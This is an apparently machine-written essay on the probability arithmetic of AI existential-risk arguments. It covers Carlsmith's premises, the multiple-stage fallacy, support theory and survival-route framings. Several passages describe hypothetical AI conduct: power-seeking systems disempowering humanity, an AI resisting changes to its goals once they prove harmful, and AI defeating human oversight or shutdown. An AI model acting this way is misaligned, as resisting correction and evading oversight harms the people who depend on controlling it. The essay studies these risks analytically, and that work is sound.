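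The three-premise version doesn't require strong incentives, so it covers every future in which the six premises are true, and others besides. Its probability should therefore be at least the six-premise result of 5.1%, but its credences multiply to 4.55% (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20). Carlsmith reports both results as about 5% and regards small differences as noise. The gap is too small to matter for his conclusion, but the two sets of credences are not strictly coherent with each other.

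### What separate credences guarantee

Readers can't use the chain rule if they have only a separate credence in each premise, formed without supposing the others. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how much those credences guarantee about a conclusion. He started from a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits to Patrick Suppes, who proved it in 1966.

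The theorem uses the uncertainty of a claim, which is 1 minus its probability. In a valid argument, meaning one whose conclusion must be true if all the premises are, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false.

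With six premises at 90%, each has an uncertainty of 0.1. These sum to 0.6, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 40%. In 100 equally likely futures, for example, each premise would be false in ten. If the premises are false in different futures, all six are true in the remaining 40. If they are all false in the same ten futures, all six are true in the other 90. Multiplying the credences gives 53%, which lies between these extremes. That figure requires either conditional credences of 90% or the assumption that the premises are independent, whereas the 40% minimum holds however they are related.

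The same calculation gives no guarantee at Carlsmith's values. If a reader took his six figures as separate credences, the uncertainties would be 0.35, 0.20, 0.60, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05, which add up to 2.15. The theorem would then limit the conclusion's uncertainty to at most 2.15, which rules nothing out because no uncertainty can exceed 1. Premises 3 and 5 are enough to remove the guarantee. Each would be false in 60 of the 100 futures, so at least one of them could be false in every future.

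Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state that this worst case is always possible when the conclusion depends on every premise. The conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties, and once that sum reaches 1, the conclusion can have a probability of zero. This can happen with ten premises at 90% each. The standard example is a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. For each ticket, "this ticket will lose" has a probability of 99.9%, but the 1,000 statements together entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

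Carlsmith's figures are conditional, however, and the theorem gives a much better answer once the premises are stated in a way that reflects this. Let each premise after the first say "if the earlier premises are true, so is this one", and count such a sentence as true whenever an earlier premise is false. The new version of premise 2 is then false only if APS systems are feasible and the incentives are weak, which has a probability of 0.65 × 0.20, or 13%. The other uncertainties follow in the same way:

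| Where the chain first breaks | Probability |
|---|---|
| APS systems are not feasible | 35% |
| Incentives are weak | 13% |
| Safe systems are not much harder to build | 31.2% |
| Power-seeking does less than $1 trillion of damage | 7.3% |
| People keep or regain control | 8.1% |
| Disempowerment is not an existential catastrophe | 0.3% |

These add up to 94.9%, so the theorem guarantees the conclusion a probability of at least 5.1%, which is exactly the chain estimate. The minimum equals the estimate because the chain can first break in only one place, so the failures never overlap. Adams and Levine note that conditional premises can lead to bounds based on products, which are sometimes far better than bounds based on sums.

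The theorem can also be too pessimistic when an argument has more premises than it needs. In an example from Adams and Levine, a telephone survey of 1,000 people records 629 as Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on every answer, so a few errors could make it false. But the conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats would still be true if 29 of those 629 answers were wrong. A refined version of the theorem gives less weight to a premise that the argument could do without. Suppose an argument needs only one of two claims, either that companies have strong incentives to build APS systems or that some group will build them out of curiosity, and a reader gives 70% to each. Each claim's uncertainty of 0.3 counts at half weight, so the pair adds 0.3 to the sum instead of 0.6.

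### Adding a second route

An author can also move some of the residual scenarios into the calculation itself by giving the argument more than one route to its conclusion. Two economists, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do this with four probabilities:

- p1 is the probability that transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives within a chosen period.
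- p2 is the probability that, if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions and humans can no longer intervene.
- p3 is the probability that, if it takes over, its goals conflict with the long-run flourishing of humanity.
- p4 is the probability that, if its goals are good when it takes over, it fails to correct them when they later turn out to be harmful.

Doom, by which they mean human extinction or permanent disempowerment, can then happen in two ways:

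p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4

The first term is an ordinary chain that ends in an AI with bad goals. The second begins with the same two steps, but the AI has good goals at the time of the takeover. Growiec and Prettner give the example of an AI whose activities release pollutants that nobody yet knows are dangerous. Once the danger becomes clear, the AI ought to change course, but it resists any change to its goals.

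If all four probabilities are 0.5, the first route contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the second contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, for a total of about 19%. Someone who considered only the first route would estimate 12.5% and miss a third of the risk. She would also wrongly conclude that perfect success at giving AI good goals before a takeover removes the danger. Setting p3 to zero in the full formula still leaves a risk of p1p2p4, or 12.5%.

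Growiec and Prettner describe their numbers as illustrations and know of no survey that has asked experts for the four probabilities. Their formula still leaves out residual scenarios such as accidents and deliberate misuse. But it may overstate the risk in one respect, because it counts every takeover by an AI with bad goals as doom, with no step at which people recover or the outcome proves tolerable. Carlsmith's fifth and sixth premises allow for both possibilities. A reader who thinks a fifth of such takeovers would not end in doom would multiply the first term by 0.8, which lowers it from 12.5% to 10%.

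### The chance that the argument is flawed

All these calculations take the argument itself for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really given its probability on the supposition that the calculation and everything behind it are sound. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the law of total probability gives:

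P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, she still thinks the disaster is very unlikely, with a probability of one in a thousand. The probability that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The probability that the argument is sound and the disaster happens is only about one in a billion. Her overall probability should therefore be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

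One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model built from it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. The probability that an argument is sound is therefore also a product of probabilities along a chain. If each part has a probability of 99%, given the earlier ones, the argument has about a 3% chance of a flaw. A simple mistake can be enough, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

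Making the report's figure smaller barely changes the overall probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Even with a figure that small, the same two guesses of one in a thousand would again give an overall probability of about one in a million. A second argument for the same conclusion would lower the overall probability if it did not share the weaknesses of the first, because the disaster would then be a serious possibility only if both arguments were flawed.

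The formula lowers a very high estimate in the same way. Suppose an argument gives a 95% probability of AI catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and would give catastrophe a 10% probability if it were. Her overall probability is (0.95 × 0.8) + (0.10 × 0.2) = 0.78. In general, the result is an average of the argument's figure and her fallback credence without it, weighted by how much she trusts the argument. Averaging nearly always raises an extremely low estimate and lowers an extremely high one, because few fallback credences are more extreme in the same direction.

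Ord and colleagues think the correction hardly matters for moderate estimates, and suggest that it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That is reasonable for a scientific calculation with a very small chance of error, but arguments about future AI are much less secure. A reader might give Carlsmith's argument a 20% chance of being seriously flawed. Carlsmith's 5.1% then becomes 4.3% if the reader thinks catastrophe is 1% likely when the argument fails, and 8.1% if the reader thinks it is 20% likely. Doubt about the argument can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on how likely the reader thinks catastrophe is without it.

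A reader should also check whether the author has already allowed for her doubts. Carlsmith writes that detailed visions of the future like his usually turn out to be wrong, and that most of the people he discusses the subject with are unusually worried about it. He tried to take both points into account, "hazily", when he chose his six credences, so a reader who lowers his 5.1% for those reasons would be counting them twice.

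## Whether many-step estimates come out too low

Carlsmith multiplied his six credences correctly, but some critics think such products tend to be too low. The best-known version of this objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. He calls the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's description and answers it point by point.

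Yudkowsky makes three claims, which need separate evidence:

- People judge a later stage without fully supposing that the earlier ones have happened.
- They avoid credences near 100%, so every extra stage pulls the product down.
- They overlook ways of reaching the outcome that bypass some of the stages.

Poor conditioning and a dislike of high credences make the product too low even as an estimate of the chain itself. Overlooked routes make the product too low for the outcome but leave it correct for the chain.

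### Failing to suppose the earlier stages

Yudkowsky's main example is the election forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver described "six stages of doom" that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Grindley reports in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* that Silver put Trump's chance of winning it at 2%. Six stages with a probability of about 52% each give the same figure. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 at every stage, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already got through the earlier ones.

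An invented model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% credence to Trump having deep support among Republican voters, which would give him a 90% chance of passing each stage. If his popularity is only a fad, his chance at each stage is 50%. For any stage considered on its own, the forecaster's credence that Trump passes is then:

(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.54

Multiplying six of these gives 2.5%. But every stage Trump passes is evidence that his support is deep. After five of them, the forecaster's credence in deep support should have risen from 10% to 68%, and her credence that he passes the sixth from 54% to 77%. The correct probability that he passes all six is:

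(0.1 × 0.9⁶) + (0.9 × 0.5⁶) = 0.067

The careless product is too low by a factor of nearly three, although the forecaster's opinion of Trump is the same in both calculations.

Something similar could happen with Carlsmith's premises. To judge the fifth, a reader has to suppose that developers deployed unsafe AI systems, that early warnings did not lead to an adequate response, and that AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage. Supposing this should also lower her opinion of how well governments and companies handle AI, which makes a recovery look less likely. If she judges the premise with her present opinion of them, her product will be too low.

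Yudkowsky adds that knowing the rule isn't enough, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see it happen. Kaufman accepts this as a reason to take staged predictions less seriously.

The Silver case is weaker evidence than it looks. A 2% event happens one time in fifty, so Trump's win doesn't prove the estimate wrong. Silver admitted to a big mistake and denied that he had only been unlucky. However, Grindley writes that Silver had not based his dismissal of Trump on the numbers. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver later told the media to "stop freaking out" about Trump's polls, and still put Trump's odds considerably below 20%. Silver's error may have been to discount the polls, which he could have done without dividing the campaign into stages.

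### Avoiding extreme credences

Suppose the right credence for each of six stages, given the earlier ones, is 97%. The product is 83%. Someone who is reluctant to go above 90% for any stage will get 53%, and someone who stops at 80% will get 26%. The error grows with the number of stages, so a ceiling of 90% gives 28% for twelve stages, however certain each one really is. Yudkowsky points out that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

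To reach 90% for a whole argument, a reader needs to average about 98.3% across six premises, or 99.1% across twelve. Few people would be that confident in claims about the future of AI, even if they would give the conclusion 90%.

The same reluctance to give extreme credences can also raise an estimate, which Yudkowsky's description leaves out. Carlsmith gives 40% to his fifth premise, that the damage grows into permanent disempowerment. If the evidence supported only 1%, and a reader refused to go below 10% for anything she couldn't rule out, her product would be ten times too high. Avoiding extremes lowers a many-step estimate only if most of the credences ought to be high.

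### Overlooking other routes

Leaving out the residual scenarios can lower an estimate substantially. A reader who shares Carlsmith's credences but gives catastrophe a 10% chance if any premise is false would estimate the risk at 14.6% with those scenarios included and 5.1% without them.

Yudkowsky doesn't think this affected Silver's prediction much, since a candidate who drops out halfway has no other way to win. An AI catastrophe could happen in other ways, which is why Carlsmith treats the product of his credences as a lower bound.

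### In defence of multiplying

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional credences gives exactly the probability that every premise is true. Any bias must come from the credences people enter or from treating the product as an estimate of something broader.

Kaufman had a personal reason to press this, because Yudkowsky had used one of his estimates as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that a company would freeze his body after death and someone would later revive him. He did this by listing the things that had to go right and multiplying their probabilities. He replies that he did condition each stage on the earlier ones, and had explained this in a footnote. For example, he gave a low probability to a simulation of his mind being too expensive to run, because a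 society that had reached that stage would probably have cheap and powerful computers.

He replies that he knew of no serious alternative route that his estimate had left out. He put the probability of reviving the frozen body directly, without scanning the brain, below 0.1%, because he thought the chemicals that protect the tissue were too toxic. He also denies being a motivated sceptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up.

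He concedes one mistake. His first version had so many categories for "other" failures that together they came to 75%. No single category looked unreasonable, but he had not meant to give so much weight to unnamed problems. Adding up the stages exposed this, and he corrected it in a later version.

Kaufman also defends the method in general. Businesses use it to predict what share of people who see an advertisement will click on it, open an account and pay, and he says these estimates do much better than guesses at the overall rate. The example supports the arithmetic, but a business can measure each step on thousands of customers and correct its figures, while nobody has observed the sequence of events in Carlsmith's premises even once. Kaufman asks for more examples before anyone concludes that the method makes estimates better or worse.

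A further defence is that estimating the conclusion directly has its own bias. Carlsmith warns that stating an argument in very few premises can hide how many things have to be true. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a catastrophe in which all six of his premises are true at 30%. Her conditional credences in the six premises must then average about 82%. When she works through the list, she may find those figures too high. Carlsmith also points out that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen.

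### The same error in reverse

An argument for catastrophe can also list several independent routes, any one of which would be enough. If there are ten routes and the right credence for each is 1%, the probability that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 10%. A reader who won't assign any route less than 5% gets about 40%. Adding routes raises the combined probability, just as adding premises lowers a product, so someone who wants a high answer will be tempted to list more routes.

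People who argue this way often give no numbers and say only that things could go wrong in many ways. This makes the inflation harder to detect, because nobody can check whether each one deserves the weight the list seems to give it.

Giving too much credence to each way an outcome could happen can make a risk estimate too low or too high, depending on which outcome the author has divided into parts. A chain of six premises that lead to catastrophe is also a list of six ways to avoid it, since catastrophe by that chain fails to happen if any premise is false. Someone who gives too much credence to each way of avoiding catastrophe will underestimate the risk, while someone who does the same with ways of causing it will overestimate the risk.

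### Comparing products with direct estimates

Carlsmith tried to test his own estimate in an appendix. His three-premise version came out at about 5%, like the original. He also restated both versions in positive terms, so that each line gave the probability that something would prevent the catastrophe, given that nothing earlier on the list had. Both positive versions imply about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

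The agreement is weak evidence about bias, because Carlsmith deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions. He found the exercise somewhat helpful but doubted that it did much to remove framing effects, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. A better test would give each version to people who had never seen the others. Carlsmith also suggests splitting the argument into many more premises, to expose requirements that the six leave implicit.

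Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave six credences that multiply to about 44%, but he stated an overall probability of 65%. If both figures refer to an AI catastrophe by 2070, they are consistent only if the missing 21 points come from the 56% of cases in which some premise is false. That implies a 37.5% chance of catastrophe in those cases, whereas Carlsmith's own addition for such scenarios implies between 1% and 2%. Kokotajlo may have disagreed with Carlsmith that much, or he may have entered conditional credences that were too low, and we can't tell which from the two totals.

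Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, surveyed superforecasters about Carlsmith's report. It asked whether the product of their credences in the six premises differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly to a catastrophe in which all six are true, and if so in which direction. Because the question covers only cases in which every premise holds, other routes to catastrophe can't explain a difference. Any difference has to come from poor conditioning, a dislike of extreme credences or a bad direct estimate. The question's weakness is that forecasters who have just worked through six premises may adjust their "direct" answers towards the product.

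The superforecasters' median credences for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, while their median for all six being true was 1%. Yudkowsky would expect a gap in this direction, but it can arise even if every forecaster multiplies perfectly. Suppose three people give two premises 80% and 20%, 20% and 80%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%, but the three people's own products are 16%, 16% and 4%, with a median of 16%. The fivefold gap is therefore not evidence that any superforecaster underestimated the chain's probability.

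Good Judgment also asked its forecasters how likely out-of-control AGI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. They gave 6%, and put the chance of AGI arriving by 2070 at 40%. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their figure for Carlsmith's argument. The later deadline and the broader description of the catastrophe could account for the whole difference.

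### Experiments on dividing up a question

Psychologists have studied how people's estimates change when someone breaks an event into parts. Their experiments used lists of causes rather than chains of conditional credences, so they apply to AI-risk estimates only by analogy.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be responsible. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems", to which people gave 7.8%. Another group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had given 39% in total. If the second group had noticed what was missing, they should have given "all other problems" about 47%, but they gave it only 14%. Experienced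 mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions.

This result supports the claim about overlooked routes. The "percentage point or two" that Carlsmith adds for scenarios outside his premises plays the same role as "all other problems", and the experiment suggests that people tend to make such additions too small. That would make the chain estimate too low for the outcome as a whole, but it wouldn't imply any error in the six credences.

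The same experiments also predict a bias within a list, because when Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people gave the two halves more probability in total than they had given the whole. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers a general explanation, which is that people judge descriptions of events, and a more detailed description seems more probable because it brings more possibilities to mind.

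Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to various causes. The average answer for "natural causes" was 58%. For heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The average for "unnatural causes" was 32%, but accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes came to 53% when students judged them separately.

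Support theory predicts that dividing an argument can lower or raise the estimated risk, depending on what the author lists. If she lists six points at which the path to catastrophe could break, readers should find it easier to think of ways to avoid catastrophe and give a lower estimate. They should give a higher one if she instead lists ways catastrophe could happen, such as engineered pandemics, hacked power grids and autonomous weapons.

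The fact that splitting changes an answer also doesn't show which answer is better. In the mortality statistics, natural causes accounted for about 92% of deaths and unnatural causes for about 8%. Splitting up the natural causes moved the students' estimate for natural deaths closer to the truth, from 58% to 73%, but splitting up the unnatural causes moved their estimate for unnatural deaths further away, from 32% to 53%.

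### A 2.6% estimate and its critics

In a recent review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a set of credences to put the probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. Max Harms wrote a detailed reply accusing him of the multiple-stage fallacy. Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that the risk is very high.

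The estimate uses five things that might prevent the catastrophe. Alignment here means giving an AI goals that are safe for people.

| What might prevent catastrophe | Credence, if nothing earlier has | Probability that nothing so far has |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
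| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, because he explicitly assumed at each step that the earlier safeguards had failed. He thought his case differed from Silver's because a candidate who survives the first few stages will very probably survive the rest, whereas it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies even if AI systems are misaligned and nobody gets a warning. He also thought people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the many probabilities an argument needs.

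Harms replies that people can say they are conditioning without actually doing it. His best evidence is the list of reasons given for the third row, which includes using reinforcement learning to shape an AI's drives and training it in many different environments. Anyone estimating the third row must already assume that ordinary training, which uses these techniques, did not work. The same reasons therefore seem to support both 70% figures.

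Merging the two rows would not change the result, since two safeguards that each have a 70% chance of working are equivalent to one with a 91% chance. The result does depend on whether a reader would still give better methods a 70% chance after learning that ordinary training had failed. If the reader would lower that chance to 30%, the final figure rises from 2.6% to 6%.

Part of Harms's attack on the second row rested on a misunderstanding. Bentham's Bulldog had written of "RLHF", or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce responses that people prefer. Harms argued that this method was too weak and might not play a large part in building superintelligence. A commenter on Harms's LessWrong essay, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had used the term for current alignment methods in general. Harms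 accepted the correction and added a note that much of the section might fail. On this broader reading, the double counting looks worse, because the second row already includes most of what the third row relies on.

Harms also thinks 60% is much too high for a shutdown after a near miss. The AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%. Using a third instead of 60% raises the original estimate to about 4.3%, or to 10% if the chance for better alignment methods is also set at only 30%.

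This objection uses the method that Harms criticises. It divides one safeguard into five requirements, which lowers the safeguard's probability and so raises the probability of catastrophe. It is open to the same doubts, since winning the struggle would make a lasting ban more likely, and a temporary ban might be enough if researchers used the time well. Another commenter on the LessWrong version pointed out that if catastrophe requires many things to go wrong, survival requires only that one of them does not.

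Bentham's Bulldog had also defended low estimates by arguing that many of the steps are uncertain on an "outside view", which means judging each step by how similar cases usually turn out rather than by its own details. Harms considers this a mistake, because the steps describe specific and unusual worlds that have no such general rate. He gives the example of a chain whose steps lead to survival instead of catastrophe. To survive superintelligent AI for a century, humanity must survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. Someone with no special knowledge of these years might think a 99% chance of surviving each one is a modest estimate, but it implies a 63% probability of extinction over the century.

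The other routes Harms mentions are a single rogue AI that holds humanity hostage while most AI systems are safe, a gradual process in which AI systems outcompete people without a war, and deliberate misuse. Bentham's Bulldog had accounted for misuse separately, in the roughly 8% he gave to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in ways other than misalignment. Adding that to his 2.6% gives between 10% and 11% if the two don't overlap. The 2.6% covers only misalignment, which is narrower than the risk many readers have in mind.

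Harms would replace the five rows with two: perhaps nobody builds superintelligence, and if somebody does, perhaps things turn out well. Bentham's Bulldog's credences imply a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds it (2.6% divided by 90%). Harms regards any estimate of that chance below 5% as overconfident or uninformed. A reader can estimate it directly, without the intermediate steps. If she arrives at 20%, she has to explain which of the later safeguards she trusts less than Bentham's Bulldog does, or accept that 20% was too high.

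## Estimating risk from the ways humanity could survive

Bentham's Bulldog arrived at 2.6% by listing things that might prevent a catastrophe and estimating the chance that all of them fail. Cappelen and colleagues turn this approach into a general method. They identify the ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years and calculate the chance that none of them happens.

They hope this will shift the burden of proof. Any particular account of how AI destroys humanity is easy to dismiss as speculation, but people who expect humanity to survive also have to believe something about how it will, and that may be just as speculative. The philosopher Leonard Dung is more even-handed, concluding in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that neither side can treat its view as the default.

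### Four routes to survival

If humanity survives, at least one premise of the two-premise argument for catastrophe must be false. Cappelen and colleagues describe four main ways that could happen.

| Route | What happens | Premise it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI will become extremely powerful |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful | AI will become extremely powerful |
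| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity | Extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity | Extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity |

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a technical plateau will protect humanity, partly because AI systems could speed up the work of improving AI. The danger may not require superintelligence, since millions of systems at roughly human level might be enough if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. Sceptics argue that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written training data. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may matter for decades, but the plateau has to last for millennia.

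A cultural plateau requires governments to agree that AI threatens human survival, give up its benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. Any country that kept developing AI could gain a large advantage, while everyone would share the risk. An AI accident might persuade governments to act, but small accidents may change little and large ones are less likely. The Hindenburg fire and the Three Mile Island meltdown held back airships and nuclear power, though neither case shows that such restraint can last a thousand years.

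As Cappelen and colleagues use the term, an AI can be aligned without sharing human values. A system that only wanted to study mathematics and was indifferent to people would be safe enough. However, almost any goal takes resources that people also want, and an AI may resist human attempts to control it. Indifferent systems might also be only a temporary solution. If one left to explore space, AI companies would go back to building systems that stayed and worked for them.

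Rory Svarc objects that conflicting goals need not end in destruction, since rival states often coexist. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that states deter one another because they are similarly powerful, and that people may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI.

Oversight has to keep working for a very long time. Every method relies on something fallible, such as a human monitor or a shutdown switch, and new capabilities may appear before anyone knows how to control them. If the chance of a fatal failure were 0.1% a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be about 95% over 3,000 years, but only about 4% between 2026 and 2070. A reader considering only the period up to Carlsmith's 2070 deadline should therefore be much more optimistic about oversight than Cappelen and colleagues are.

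### Multiplying the chances of failure

Let T, C, A and O stand for the success of the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, and D for the destruction of humanity. If these are the only routes to survival, the chain rule gives:

P(D) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. If each route has a 50% chance of success, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. They also work out the result for several imaginary people with other credences:

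| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Their paper also contains two numerical mistakes. They say that someone who gives each route a chance between 5% and 25% should put the risk between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ is about 0.32. They also write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but it is the pessimist who considers destruction 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99% and the pessimist puts it at 34%,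 which differ by a factor of about three.

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's credences because every route to survival faces serious difficulties. They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". To support this, they imagine someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the risk below 5%, she must also give alignment and oversight together a chance of at least 75%.

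They consider this a strong commitment, but two routes with a 50% chance each already give a 75% chance of survival. The 5% threshold is also very close to the moderate optimist's risk estimate, which falls to 4.9% if he raises all four of his credences from 50% to 53%. The difficulties may well rule out 90% for every route, but it is much harder to see how they could rule out 53%.

### The same beliefs in both framings

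Anyone with coherent credences gets the same risk estimate from asking about survival as from asking about catastrophe. On the alignment fan's credences, scientific barriers save humanity in 100 of 1,000 equally likely futures. A ban saves it in 180 of the other 900, alignment in 360 of the remaining 720, and oversight in 144 of the last 360. AI destroys humanity in the 216 futures left, or 21.6%.

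The two premises lead to the same figure. AI becomes extremely powerful in 720 of the 1,000 futures, so the alignment fan's credence in the first premise is 72%. It destroys humanity in 216 of those 720, so his credence that AI will destroy humanity if it becomes extremely powerful is 30%. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.30 gives 0.216, or 21.6%.

People's answers may not fit together this well. Suppose a reader gives the same four estimates for survival but, when asked directly, says that extremely powerful AI would have only a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Her credences in the two premises then imply a risk of 7.2%, a third of the 21.6% implied by her survival estimates. Both figures are for the same event, so the 14.4-point gap measures an inconsistency in her judgement.

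She can't tell from the gap which estimate to change. She could raise the 10% to 30%, or keep it and raise her credence in oversight from 40% to 80%. Alignment and oversight would then both fail in 10% of the futures with extremely powerful AI (0.5 × 0.2).

This test works only if both figures are about the same claim. The moderate optimist's 6.25% can't be checked against Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%, because the two have different deadlines and cover different kinds of catastrophe.

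### Whether survival needs many things to go right

Nate Soares and the forecaster Eli Lifland, who both reviewed Carlsmith's report, think its framing leads people to underestimate the risk. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's conjunctive model, in which catastrophe requires all six of his conditions, with Soares's disjunctive model, in which any one of several conditions is enough. Survival in Soares's model therefore requires avoiding all of those conditions.

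Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting misuse. In his view, humanity needs a strategy for deploying AGI that prevents global destruction, a solution to the technical alignment problem, and organisations that can manage the deployment safely.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives survival a similar structure. It sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans by who intends the killing: states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. Humanity survives only if it prevents all five, which the paper calls a tautology. If the chance of preventing each were 90%, given success with the earlier ones, the chance of survival would be 59%. With a 99% chance for each, it would be 95%. Having five requirements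 therefore doesn't show that survival is unlikely unless some of them are hard to meet.

Cappelen and colleagues hold that one successful route to survival is enough. Soares's view is compatible with theirs, because a single route may have several requirements. Suppose the moderate optimist decides that alignment would need all three items on Soares's list, and gives each a 70% chance if the earlier ones are in place. The chance of all three is then about 34%. If he had given alignment 50% without considering its requirements, he now has a reason to reconsider. Lowering that to 34% would raise his overall risk from 6.25% to 8.2%.

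Lifland is concerned about how many people might build dangerous AI. He thinks Carlsmith's premises prompt readers to ask how likely one system, or one set of systems, is to disempower humanity, when they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. If 20 developers each have an independent 95% chance of not deploying one, the chance that none of them does is only 36%. Lifland compares reaching that state to reaching a "win condition" in a board game, a position players often aim for, from which they can be fairly confident of winning.

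Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where no one deploys such systems, but he thought estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would be too broad, because it would bring in misuse, merely mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland granted that this would make the project harder, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

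Both critics also gave high estimates within Carlsmith's framing, which suggests that the framing explains only part of the disagreement. Lifland's credences in the six premises multiply to 30%. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares 2021) uses the three-premise version, for which Carlsmith's credences were 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and suspected that even this was too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

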